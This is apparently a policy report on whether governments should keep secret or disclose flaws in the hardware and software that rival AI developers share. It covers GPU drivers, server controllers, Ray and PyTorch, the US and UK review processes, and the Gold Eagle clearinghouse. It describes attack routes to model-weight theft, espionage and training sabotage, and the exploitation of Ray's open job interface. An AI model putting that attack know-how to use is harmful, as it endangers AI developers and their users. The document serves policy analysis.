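# Keeping Software and Hardware Flaws Secret When Rival AI Developers Use the Same Systems

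## Zero-day flaws and the systems AI developers share

Governments look for security flaws in software and hardware, and sometimes keep a new one secret so that their intelligence services, armed forces or police can use it. This is called retention. The alternative is disclosure, or telling the product's vendor or maintainer, who can then fix the flaw. Retention leaves every user of the product exposed, so it is riskiest when a government's own side depends on the same product as its opponents. AI developers in rival countries are in roughly that position, because they train and run their models on much of the same hardware and software.

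In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency finds a flaw in the driver for a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. A driver is the software through which an operating system controls a device. The flaw lets a program with ordinary permissions take full control of the machine it runs on. A leading AI developer in a rival country uses the driver on thousands of servers in its training cluster, which the agency wants to see inside. AI developers at home and in allied countries use the same driver. If the agency reports the flaw, the vendor will fix it for everyone, including the rival. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, developers at home stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

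The case is hypothetical because no known public record shows a government holding a flaw in an AI component, but its premise is realistic. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) explains that NVIDIA, the American chip designer, ships one common driver for everything from laptops to the most advanced AI work in the cloud. Its installation instructions cover Kylin, a Chinese version of the Linux operating system, as well as Red Hat and Amazon Linux.

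### The life of a flaw

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit. The U.S. government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter is *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The charter's definition of a flaw covers hardware design and security procedures as well as code. The process excludes simple misconfiguration, such as a cluster whose administrator forgot to set a password.

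An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to make a system do something it should not. In the GPU driver case, the flaw is the vendor's programming error, and the exploit is the program the agency writes to take advantage of it. Once the vendor corrects the error, the exploit stops working on every machine that has the corrected version but still works on the others.

A zero-day is an exploitable flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some systems. The vendor usually knows about a flaw for weeks or months before the public does. The U.S. Government treats a flaw as publicly known, and therefore no longer a zero-day, as soon as the vendor learns of it, even though users are no safer yet.

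The agency's flaw may have sat in the driver for years before anyone noticed it. Many kinds of people have a use for a zero-day once it is found. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of such flaws, lists criminals, militaries, governments, and defenders who test their own systems. A finder who wants the flaw fixed reports it to the vendor. At NVIDIA, a security response team investigates the report, prepares a fix and keeps the finder informed. The company asks finders to publish nothing until it has released an update or a workaround. If customers need to download the fix, the flaw receives a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue, and NVIDIA posts a security bulletin. NVIDIA deliberately limits the detail in these bulletins, giving customers enough to protect themselves but no exploit code. The bulletins can still be long. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性*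 (2026), a Japanese news report, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver on 30 September 2026 and rated 63 of them high in severity.

NVIDIA promises no date for a fix, but some people who find flaws set their own deadlines. Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even without a fix, though it allows a short grace period if one is nearly ready. If the team finds that attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. When a vendor meets the 90-day deadline, the team gives users a further 30 days to install the fix before it publishes the details.

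Even after a fix is ready, it may take time to reach the machines that need it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, distinguished two delays. In the first, the "upstream patch gap", the maker of a component has a fix ready, but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet passed it on. The second is the more familiar "patch gap", between the release of a fix and the moment a user installs it. Willis reported that the upstream gap considerably lengthened the life of flaws in chipsets and their drivers, the kind of component his team had recently focused on.

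AI servers have the same supply chain. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its researchers found 18 flaws in the firmware of a small controller common in data-centre servers, and wrote nine working exploits to see how serious they were. NVIDIA reported the flaws to the firmware's vendor, American Megatrends (AMI), which patched them and then had to coordinate the fixes across its own customers. Meanwhile, NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers so that its customers could act before AMI's formal notices arrived.

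Whoever runs the cluster takes the last step, installing the new driver. It takes effect only after the old one unloads, which means stopping the jobs on that server, so a developer in the middle of a long training run has a reason to wait. Some operators also question whether they need to patch at all. OSG (2026), a body that serves research computing clusters, sent its members a high-priority notice in May 2026 about a batch of NVIDIA driver flaws, including CVE-2026-24187. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for GPU servers at a financial firm asked whether patching that flaw was mandatory on a network with no outside connection.

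Delay in patching matters more after a flaw is disclosed than before, because attackers can then study the fix. They can compare the software before and after the fix to work out which flaw the vendor removed, a technique known as patch diffing. Part of this comparison is easy with NVIDIA's driver, because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every release. The U.S. government's standard questions for deciding whether to disclose a flaw include how likely adversaries are to reverse engineer the patch, and what percentage of systems will stay unpatched for more than a year or forever. Disclosing the GPU driver flaw would protect domestic developers who patch quickly, but for a while it could leave slower ones worse off than if the flaw had stayed secret.

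### The layers of the AI stack

The driver is one of several layers in the AI stack, meaning all the hardware and software that developers use to train and run models. The layers are listed here from the bottom up.

| Layer | Job | Who maintains it | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and firmware | The chip does the arithmetic, and the low-level code built into it starts and controls it. | The chip's designer, such as NVIDIA, AMD or Huawei | Mostly closed |
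| Server management controller | A small separate computer lets staff watch, restart and update a server from a distance. | Firmware firms such as AMI, server makers, the OpenBMC project | Closed or open, depending on the product |
| Driver | It carries work and data between the operating system and the accelerator. | The chip's designer | Partly open at NVIDIA |
| Container tools | They package a program with everything it needs and give the package access to the GPU. | NVIDIA, for its own toolkit | Open |
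| Operating system | It shares out a server's memory and processors among programs and keeps the programs apart. | The Linux developer community | Open |
| Orchestration software | It assigns work to the machines of a cluster. | NVIDIA for Slurm, Linux Foundation projects for Kubernetes and Ray | Open |
| Machine learning framework | It turns a researcher's description of a model into operations the chip can carry out. | The PyTorch Foundation, for PyTorch | Open |
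| Model-serving software | It runs a finished model and returns answers to users. | The PyTorch Foundation for vLLM, LMSYS for SGLang | Open |

The kernel modules are the part of NVIDIA's driver that matters most for security, since they run inside the core of the operating system with its full powers. NVIDIA offers an open and a proprietary version of these modules, both built from the same underlying code, and Blackwell and later chips work only with the open one. But the company has moved most of its proprietary functions into closed firmware, according to the article *The next Nvidia driver makes even more GPUs “open”*. Outsiders can therefore read some of the code that controls the chip but have to reverse engineer the rest.

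The management controller is usually called a baseboard management controller, or BMC. It works separately from the operating system and stays available even when the server is shut down, according to a joint alert from the National Security Agency and CISA (2023), the American civilian cybersecurity agency. Antivirus and monitoring programs run above it and do not inspect it. InfoQ (2026) reported researchers' warnings that an attacker who gets into the controller could stay there after the owner has wiped and reinstalled the operating system. Large AI systems contain many of these controllers. AMI's *Inside the Inaugural OpenBMC Meetup* quotes an NVIDIA engineer's count of about 60 different implementations of OpenBMC, an open alternative to the older proprietary firmware, in a single rack of the company's GB200 servers. Larabel (2024), in *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source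 OpenBMC Train*, listed Intel, Microsoft, Google and Meta among OpenBMC's backers.

Higher up the stack, nearly everything is open source, and a few organisations maintain it. NVIDIA publishes its Container Toolkit under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the main developer of the job scheduler Slurm. Slurm runs on more than half of the hundred fastest listed supercomputers, and developers of large AI models use it for training. NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open and neutral between hardware vendors. Slurm's security file now directs people who find flaws to NVIDIA, so one company receives the reports for the driver, the container tools and a leading scheduler.

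Most of the remaining projects belong to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, or to its subsidiary, the PyTorch Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* lists six projects that the foundation hosts, including PyTorch, Ray and vLLM. Ray lets engineers scale a job from one machine to thousands, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). Ray's creators, Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, list xAI, Thinking Machines, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among its users in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (2025). The University of California, Berkeley, contributed vLLM, which runs on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon, according to the PyTorch Foundation. SGLang, similar serving software under the non-profit LMSYS, supports both NVIDIA's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers say it runs on more than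 400,000 GPUs worldwide. Two developers that use entirely different chips can therefore share a flaw in their serving software.

### Three harms

What an intruder can do with a flaw depends first on the access they already have. CVE-2026-24187, the driver flaw in the forum post, has a local attack vector, which means the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The flaw in the GPU driver case is also local. To use it against the rival, the agency would first need another way in, such as a stolen password or a second flaw. Anyone attacking domestic developers would also need another way in, except at a cloud company that rents GPUs to strangers, where a paying customer can already run programs.

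From there an intruder could do three kinds of harm to an AI developer.

- **Theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The files are large, so a thief has to get a great deal of data out of the cluster unnoticed.
- **Spying.** An intruder can read the training code, the data, the results of experiments or the questions that users put to a model. The developer keeps its lead in the model itself but loses its secrets, and a spy who stays hidden can go on learning for months.
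- **Sabotage of training.** An intruder can crash a training run, or quietly alter its data, code or numbers so that the model comes out worse. A crash is obvious. A quiet change may pass for an ordinary research failure.

Security engineers sort such damage by whether it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and the U.S. Government uses the same three words in defining a flaw. Theft and spying breach confidentiality. Sabotage affects integrity if it alters the work and availability if it stops the work. Real driver flaws can do all three kinds of damage. The NVD's *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, an entry in the American government's flaw database, describes an error in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could leak sensitive memory and lead to information disclosure, data tampering or denial of service. Debian's *CVE-2026-24190* describes an error in the driver's kernel-mode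 code and also lists escalation of privileges, the step the invented agency needs. Both entries use standard labels for what a flaw might allow, and neither is evidence that anyone has stolen weights or spoiled a training run through a GPU driver.

The harm the agency hopes to do may differ from the harm its own side risks. The agency may only want to read the rival's experimental results, while a foreign service that finds the same flaw may want to copy the best model in the agency's own country. Counting the exposed machines on each side would not reveal this difference.

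Whether keeping such a flaw secret harms one's own side more than it helps depends on how much of their software and hardware the two sides share, how often other people find the same flaw, how often such secrets leak, whether a government can quietly protect its own developers, and how useful the flaw is while it still works.

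## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

The United States has published more detail than most governments about how it makes this choice. Its procedure began with a problem inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and also helps defend American ones. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendors. An interagency process for settling such cases took effect in February 2010, and the White House published the current charter for it in November 2017. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Healey now argue that it has to change because AI tools are finding so many flaws.

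### The American procedure

Under the charter, U.S. Government policy is to disclose the flaws its agencies discover unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. On paper, whoever wants to keep a flaw secret must justify doing so. But the charter does not define "overriding", and the officials who apply the test meet in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the justification must be in practice.

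To enter the process, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government learned of the flaw after 16 February 2010, when the original process took effect, though agencies may submit older ones too. The agency in the GPU driver case would then go through these steps:

1. The agency notifies the secretariat of the process as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosure or retention.
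2. Within one business day, the secretariat alerts the other agencies and asks whether any of them has an equity, meaning a recognised interest in the outcome.
3. An agency that claims an equity has five business days to say whether it agrees with the recommendation.
4. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven business days to discuss the case and look for a consensus.
5. The Equities Review Board takes up any case the experts cannot settle. It also tries for consensus, and votes if that fails.
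6. An agency that disagrees with the board can contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where feasible. If the decision is to retain, the board reviews the case every year until the government discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or something else removes the danger.

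A disputed flaw could take about eight weeks to reach the vendor, even without an appeal. Notice and discussion take up to 13 business days, the board meets only once a month unless a case is urgent, and disclosure can take another seven business days. This period begins when the flaw is submitted, and the charter sets no fixed deadline for submission. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, a year can pass before it has to review that decision. The facts may change sooner, for example if a domestic developer moves its most valuable training run onto the affected machines.

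The board's members come from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy, along with the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. Some have their own reasons to care about AI hardware, such as the Energy Department, whose laboratories run large GPU supercomputers. But no vendor or AI developer sits on the board, and a developer would not normally learn that the board was discussing a flaw in its systems. The developer's interests come up only if a department such as Commerce or Homeland Security knows enough about AI clusters to raise them.

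The NSA provides the secretariat, which circulates notices, arranges discussions, keeps records and writes an annual report. If another agency finds a flaw in cryptography that the NSA has certified, the NSA takes over the case and submits it. The NSA's role is uncomfortable because it is also among the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. But it has the technical staff and secure systems for the job, as well as a defensive mission of its own, and it cannot decide a contested case alone. Under the charter, the White House cybersecurity coordinator directs the process. The White House abolished that post in 2018, but the charter allows "an equivalent successor" to take over.

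### The GPU driver flaw before the board

Annex B of the charter lists the questions that agencies should consider about defence, the value of the flaw in operations, and relations with industry and other countries. The table applies the main questions to the hypothetical GPU driver flaw. The answers are illustrative, since no government has published its reasoning about such a case.

| Question | Answer for the GPU driver flaw | Which way it pulls |
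|---|---|---|
| Where do people use the product, and how widely? | Clusters with NVIDIA chips run it at home, in allied countries and in the rival country. | Disclosure |
| What access does an attacker need? | The attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. | Retention |
| Can the flaw do harm by itself? | Usually not, except where a cloud company rents GPUs to strangers. | Retention, apart from cloud companies |
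| How likely are others to find it? | Outsiders can read the source code of the kernel modules, but much of the rest is closed. | Disclosure, if discovery is likely |
| How much do users rely on the product's security? | The driver has the operating system's full powers on machines that hold model weights. | Disclosure |
| Will the vendor produce an effective fix? | Almost certainly. NVIDIA has a security team and one common driver to repair. | Disclosure |
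| Will attackers work out the flaw from the fix? | Probably, because they can compare the old and new source code. | Retention |
| Will users install the fix? | Most will in time, but some will wait for a training run to end. | Retention, while they wait |
| Can defenders detect an attack? | Often not. An intruder with full control can mislead monitoring software. | Disclosure |
| What is the flaw worth in operations? | It could open the rival's training servers once the agency has another way in. | Retention |
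| Does the agency have other means to the same end? | The answer depends on what else it holds, such as a source inside the company. | Disclosure, if it does |
| Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | It might, if the agency learned of the flaw by watching a foreign service. | Retention, in that event |
| What if the government's knowledge came out? | NVIDIA and allied governments would have reason to trust it less. | Disclosure |

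Annex B gives its questions no weights and no passing score, so adding up the right-hand column would not settle the case. A single answer can outweigh the rest. If the rival's cluster were the only place to learn something of great military importance, the agency would have a strong argument for keeping the flaw secret, despite all the defensive reasons to disclose it. That argument would be very weak if the agency already had a reliable source inside the company.

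Two of the answers are less certain than they look. The first is about how hard it is for an attacker to run a program on the machine, which depends on the other software in the cluster. Some common AI tools will run a program for anyone who can reach them over the network. If the board considers only the driver, it will overestimate how well domestic developers are protected.

The government also considers whether it could detect other people using the flaw. If it could do so reliably, it could keep the flaw secret for a while and disclose it as soon as it saw someone else using it. But a flaw that gives an intruder full control of the operating system also lets the intruder hide, so finding no sign of use is weak evidence that nobody else is using it. The board faces the same problem at the annual review, when it may have no new information about who else knows of the flaw.

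Under the charter, agencies should also consider how widely a product is used, how much its users rely on it, and how severe the flaw is. Prevalence is a reasonable guide for the GPU driver, but it would be a poor one for specialised software found only in the largest training clusters. Such software might run at only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so a count of users would make it look unimportant even if those organisations held the most valuable domestic models. Considering reliance and severity could correct for this, provided someone involved in the decision knew what the machines were used for.

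### What the board never sees

All of this applies only to flaws that enter the process, and the charter allows several exceptions. Annex C, which is classified, contains more, so the public cannot know whether they include any kind of AI target.

Agreements with outsiders can also keep a flaw secret. A foreign government or private company may tell an agency about a flaw on condition that it tells nobody else, and the charter accepts that such an agreement may limit what the government can disclose. In 2016, under the earlier rules, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into an iPhone that belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. It said that it had not bought the rights to the technical details and so did not know enough about the flaw to submit it for review. If an agency acquired a tool for breaking into GPU servers on the same terms, the board would be unable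 to review the flaw.

The charter also exempts flaws found through open, unclassified, federally funded research. This exemption matters less because the researchers would normally publish their findings.

The remaining exclusions concern what counts as a flaw. The charter excludes misconfiguration, misuse of a product's features, misuse of engineering and configuration tools, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design. These exclusions are sensible because a vendor cannot repair its customers' careless settings and already knows which protections it chose to leave out. If agencies had to submit every such weakness, the board would spend its time on problems that disclosure to a vendor could not fix.

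These exclusions cover an unusual amount of AI software, however, because developers built much of it for clusters where every machine and user was assumed to be trustworthy. PyTorch's security policy warns that its tools for spreading work over many machines have no authorisation step and send messages unencrypted. vLLM's documentation has a similar warning about traffic between servers. The maintainers made these choices partly for speed and expect operators to isolate the network, so an intruder who gets into that network can go further without a zero-day.

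A small difference can also determine whether something counts as a feature or a flaw. PyTorch's traditional format for saved models can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. PyTorch's maintainers have long warned users in the documentation to load only files they trust, so an agency that hid a program in a model file would be misusing a known feature. PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode meant to block such code. In 2025 the maintainers acknowledged a way around the restriction as a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, after fixing it in a new release. Either method would let an attacker take over a researcher's machine, but only the second would have met the charter's definition.

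#### The dispute over Ray

Ray became the best-known case. Its job-submission interface accepts programs and runs them, and for most of Ray's history it required no password or other proof of identity. Anyone who could reach the interface could therefore run any program on the cluster.

In 2023, security researchers reported Ray's missing authentication and several other problems to Anyscale, the company behind Ray. Anyscale fixed the other problems but disputed that the missing authentication (CVE-2023-48022) was a flaw. It argued that it had already told users in Ray's documentation to keep the software inside a strictly controlled network, and that Ray was meant to run other people's code. The American government's flaw database listed the report as critical and included Anyscale's objection.

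Many users had not followed the documentation. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters exposed to the internet for about seven months. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could reach passwords, databases and AI models on them. Because of the dispute, some scanning tools had not flagged the problem, and Oligo called it a "shadow vulnerability". Oligo reported a second wave of attacks in November 2025. In version 2.52, Ray's developers then added token authentication, which makes each user present a secret code, but left it off by default.

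An intelligence agency that noticed the open interface in 2022 could have concluded, as Anyscale did from its own documentation, that the product lacked authentication by design. On that reading, the agency had no flaw to submit under the charter. It could have used the interface against a foreign developer without interagency review, even while developers in its own country were leaving the same interface open. There is no evidence that any agency did so. Once Anyscale had received the reports, the process would not have applied anyway, because the vendor already knew.

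Submitting the flaw to the board also seems unlikely to have helped. The board's main remedy is to tell the vendor, and Anyscale did not agree that anything needed fixing. Domestic developers needed a warning to check their networks. Any agency can issue one without the board, but the charter does not require agencies to consider whether to do so.

An intruder could submit a job through Ray's open interface and then use the driver flaw to take full control of the machine that ran it. The board would review the driver flaw and might rate it as less serious because it requires prior access, but it would never review the open interface that makes that access easy to get.

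### The published figures

A December 2019 law requires the ODNI to report to Congress on the process every year. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified part must state how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they excluded from review and how many they disclosed. Only a short appendix is unclassified. Senator Ron Wyden published the fiscal 2023 appendix in the last days of the Biden administration, and it was apparently the first to reach the public.

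ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public that year. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other 10 were reconsidered cases from earlier years, which suggests that the government sometimes discloses a flaw after holding it for a while. The appendix does not give the ages of those 10 flaws or the reasons the government changed its decisions.

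The most important number, the count of retained flaws, is missing, so the 39 disclosed flaws could be nearly everything the agencies submitted or a small fraction of it. The only public figure that resembles a disclosure rate comes from the NSA, which announced in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure covered only one agency's process, and the NSA did not say how long it had used any of those flaws before disclosing them. It also did not indicate how severe the remaining flaws were, so it could have kept the few that mattered most.

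The ODNI could not say how many of the 39 flaws the vendors had patched, because the intelligence community does not collect that information. The charter, however, calls for the disclosing agency to follow up with the vendor so that the board can judge whether the response is good enough. Individual agencies may be doing this without reporting the results to anyone who compiles them. Even so, disclosure protects users only if the flaws are patched, and the government has no public measure of how many are.

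Figures for later years do not appear to be public. The 2023 appendix does not break its total down by product, so there is no way to know whether any of the 39 flaws was in a GPU driver, a management controller or a machine learning framework. The classified report may not show this either, since the law requires only total counts. An American agency could have reported a flaw in an AI component, or kept one secret for years, without these statistics showing it.

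### Britain and other allies

Britain published an outline of its own procedure in November 2018. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, runs the procedure, and the default is also to disclose. Each flaw first goes to a panel of technical experts from across the intelligence community, including GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If the panel cannot agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The head of the NCSC leads the committee that oversees the process, and can send exceptionally difficult cases to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, to the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret.

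The British criteria are similar to the American ones, but the list is shorter. Officials consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much the intelligence services need it, and how much danger keeping it secret would pose to people in Britain and allied countries.

The two countries use different safeguards. The American board gives votes to departments outside intelligence, such as Commerce and the Treasury, but an agency with a large offensive mission keeps the board's records. In the British process, defenders hold the senior positions, but they work for the same organisation as the people who want to use the flaw. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge outside GCHQ, reviews how GCHQ runs the process. Neither country publishes the number of flaws it retains.

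GCHQ exempts some flaws from review, including those in software its vendor no longer supports and those a partner put through a similar review before sharing them. The second exemption matters for AI because allied countries use the same products. Suppose the NSA retains the GPU driver flaw and then shares it with GCHQ. GCHQ would not have to conduct its own review, even though Google DeepMind, based in London, faces different risks from a laboratory in California. The American review may have considered British users, since the criteria in Annex B include where people use the product. The criterion on international relations is narrower, though, and covers the damage if other governments learned that the US knew about the flaw. An allied developer could therefore be exposed to a flaw that officials in its own country never reviewed.

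Other allies have published less. The Australian Signals Directorate issued principles in 2019 under which it normally discloses the flaws it finds, but may keep one that offers an unusual opportunity to gather foreign intelligence. Canada's signals intelligence agency has described a similar framework for weighing disclosure against intelligence gathering. Germany's 2021 cybersecurity strategy set responsible handling of zero-days as a goal. Dutch member of parliament Kees Verhoeven proposed a law in 2019 that would have created a formal review. These published outlines cover flaws in general and have no special provision for AI components.

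### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In 2026 the American government opened another channel for learning of flaws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteered to take part (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, find and confirm flaws itself, and help distribute patches. It opened as Gold Eagle in mid-July. According to the White House (2026), it immediately began receiving reports from across industry.

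The programme receives reports through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute is a federally funded research centre that operates the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed flaw reports between finders and vendors for decades. Anyone may submit a report, as Cybersecurity Dive explained at the launch, and the programme concentrates on open-source software. Most of the upper layers of the AI stack are open source, so it could well receive reports about Ray, PyTorch or vLLM.

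This arrangement puts the people who fix flaws close to the people who use them. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director, among others, when it forms the clearinghouse. *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, goes further and describes the clearinghouse as "composed of" the NSA's director and the other officials named in the order. The difference matters because a member would probably see what the clearinghouse holds, while an adviser on its design need not.

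Neither the order nor the White House's launch statement contains a rule that keeps the reports from those who would use them offensively. The order also does not mention the VEP. The launch statement presents the programme as wholly defensive and quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth on the aim "to relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". Detailed terms for VINCE or guidance for the agencies involved might contain such a restriction.

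The VEP may not fill the gap, because its charter exempts flaws found through security research or incident response if the intention is to disclose them quickly, which is Gold Eagle's stated purpose. The board may therefore not review such a flaw, even when the government learns of it before the vendor does. The exemption lets these reports skip the debate about retention, but it does not forbid an agency that reads a report from using the flaw until the patch is ready.

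The government set a clearer rule in 2020, when CISA ordered civilian agencies to accept public reports of flaws in their own internet systems and prohibited them from putting those reports into the VEP or any similar process. CISA also gave the agencies a model policy that limited use of the information to defensive purposes. These provisions covered government websites and similar systems, so they would not automatically extend to a report about someone else's GPU software.

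The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is probably the closest thing to a legal limit on Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters that the Act made the programme possible, according to The Record. It protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and flaws, and it restricts what federal agencies may do with that information. The permitted uses include protecting computer systems, identifying flaws and prosecuting certain crimes, but not breaking into a foreign AI developer.

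Two doubts remain about how much protection the Act gives. An agency might argue that spying on a hostile hacking group is a permitted use because it protects American systems, though that would be harder to argue about a rival's training cluster. The Act could also lapse, since in February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September. Its limits would still apply to information that companies shared while it was in force, but not to later reports.

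Any offensive use would have to be quick because the reported flaws are due to be fixed, though the time available depends partly on money. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, said that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". A backlog would make the store more valuable to a foreign thief and to an offensive unit at home.

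Gold Eagle may matter less for AI components than its launch suggested. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, a software security company, expects most finders to keep reporting first to vendors and maintainers, which for the GPU driver means NVIDIA. Once NVIDIA knows, the government no longer has to decide whether to tell it. The question of offensive use arises mainly for flaws that reach the clearinghouse first, such as those its own scanning discovers or those in open-source projects whose volunteers cannot keep up with reports. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that such coordination depends on trust. The government would give up little by publicly promising to use the reports only for defence if it has no other plans for them, and the promise would give finders a reason to send more.

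## The case for keeping some flaws in AI components

Defenders of retention do not usually argue for keeping every flaw. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended it in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do* (2017). He thought it irresponsible to withhold every flaw and reckless to disclose every one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a separate argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predicting that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

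Joyce does not mention AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss whether to keep flaws secret. The strongest case for keeping flaws in AI components joins the two arguments and adds some steps of its own:

1. Some serious threats are visible only through a flaw that the government has kept. Joyce and the charter both say so.
2. Disclosing one flaw leaves adversaries with others to use. Joyce and the charter say this too.
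3. Rival governments will go on collecting flaws whatever the United States does. Joyce says this of adversaries in general.
4. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, they would threaten to sabotage its project. This is the central claim of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.
5. To make that threat credible, a state needs to have prepared its access to the rival's systems in advance. This is an extension of their argument.
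6. Some of that access depends on flaws in AI components that the rival does not know about. This is also an extension.
7. A few of those flaws are so hard for anyone else to find or use that keeping them adds little danger at home. The general idea is an old one in signals intelligence, but its application to AI components is an extension.

If all seven are true, the government should keep those few flaws and disclose the rest.

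### Seeing threats and leaving other flaws in place

Joyce began with a conflict between two government duties: pursuing criminals and hostile states online, and making everyone's systems harder to attack. Exploits help with the first duty because they let investigators enter the systems that intruders use, identify the people responsible, collect evidence and prepare a response. Joyce wanted to preserve "some select capability" against the most skilled opponents, whose activity might otherwise go unnoticed. In the charter, the U.S. Government makes the stronger claim that keeping a flaw is often the only way to discover significant intrusions.

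An AI developer could benefit when an agency keeps a flaw secret. Suppose a foreign service has copied the developer's model weights and is running the model on a cluster abroad, and the developer's logs show nothing unusual. An agency could use the GPU driver flaw to look inside the cluster, recognise the model and warn the developer. It would then have protected one of the companies it had left exposed by keeping the flaw secret. But neither Joyce nor the charter describes any real case, so the public cannot judge how often a kept flaw reveals something that other sources would have missed.

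Joyce also thought disclosure was unlikely to close the holes adversaries use, because the government cannot see which flaws they are finding. For example, if a hypothetical driver has 200 flaws that a skilled team could find with equal ease, and a rival service knows five of them, any one flaw the Americans discover has a 2.5 per cent chance of being among those five. Fixing it would almost always leave the rival with all five.

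However, some flaws are easier to find than others, and teams with similar tools tend to look in similar places, so the overlap could be much larger. The government does not know which flaws its adversaries hold, so it cannot conclude that the overlap is small.

The idea that other flaws will always remain has better support. *From Chaos to Capability*, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's report on a discussion among thirty experts at Dartmouth College in October 2025, describes a theory that any sufficiently complex program contains "weird machines", ways of computing that its designers never intended and that an attacker can use. On this theory, one should assume that exploits exist for any large system, and a GPU driver would still have flaws after any number of disclosures.

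If flaws are plentiful, an agency that discloses one can look for another. Defenders of keeping flaws secret can reply that replacements are expensive. *Crash (exploit) and burn*, an Atlantic Council study (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), found that zero-days were becoming harder and more expensive to exploit, and that a government that buys an exploit has no guarantee of finding a similar one later.

AI may be weakening that reply. The Dartmouth participants had seen no public leap in AI-built exploits by October 2025. In June 2026, The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws, and that a criminal had used an AI model to find a zero-day and build a working exploit for it. Most new flaws would be useless against a particular training cluster, but an agency that can find replacements quickly loses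 less by disclosing a flaw.

### Competition with China

Joyce called a policy of disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since adversaries would not end their own programmes in return. He knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found. DeSombre Bernsen's study supports this argument in the case of China. She writes that since 2016 China has been directing the East Asian market in zero-days towards its military and intelligence services, partly for its own use and partly to keep the same exploits from the United States. She judges that China's domestic supply "dwarfs" the American one. A Chinese rule also requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government.

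American agencies want extremely accurate and stealthy exploits, which tend to be expensive. Chinese agencies contract out more of the work and get more use from each exploit, partly by continuing to use it as an n-day after the flaw becomes public. An American agency therefore loses more when a single zero-day becomes useless.

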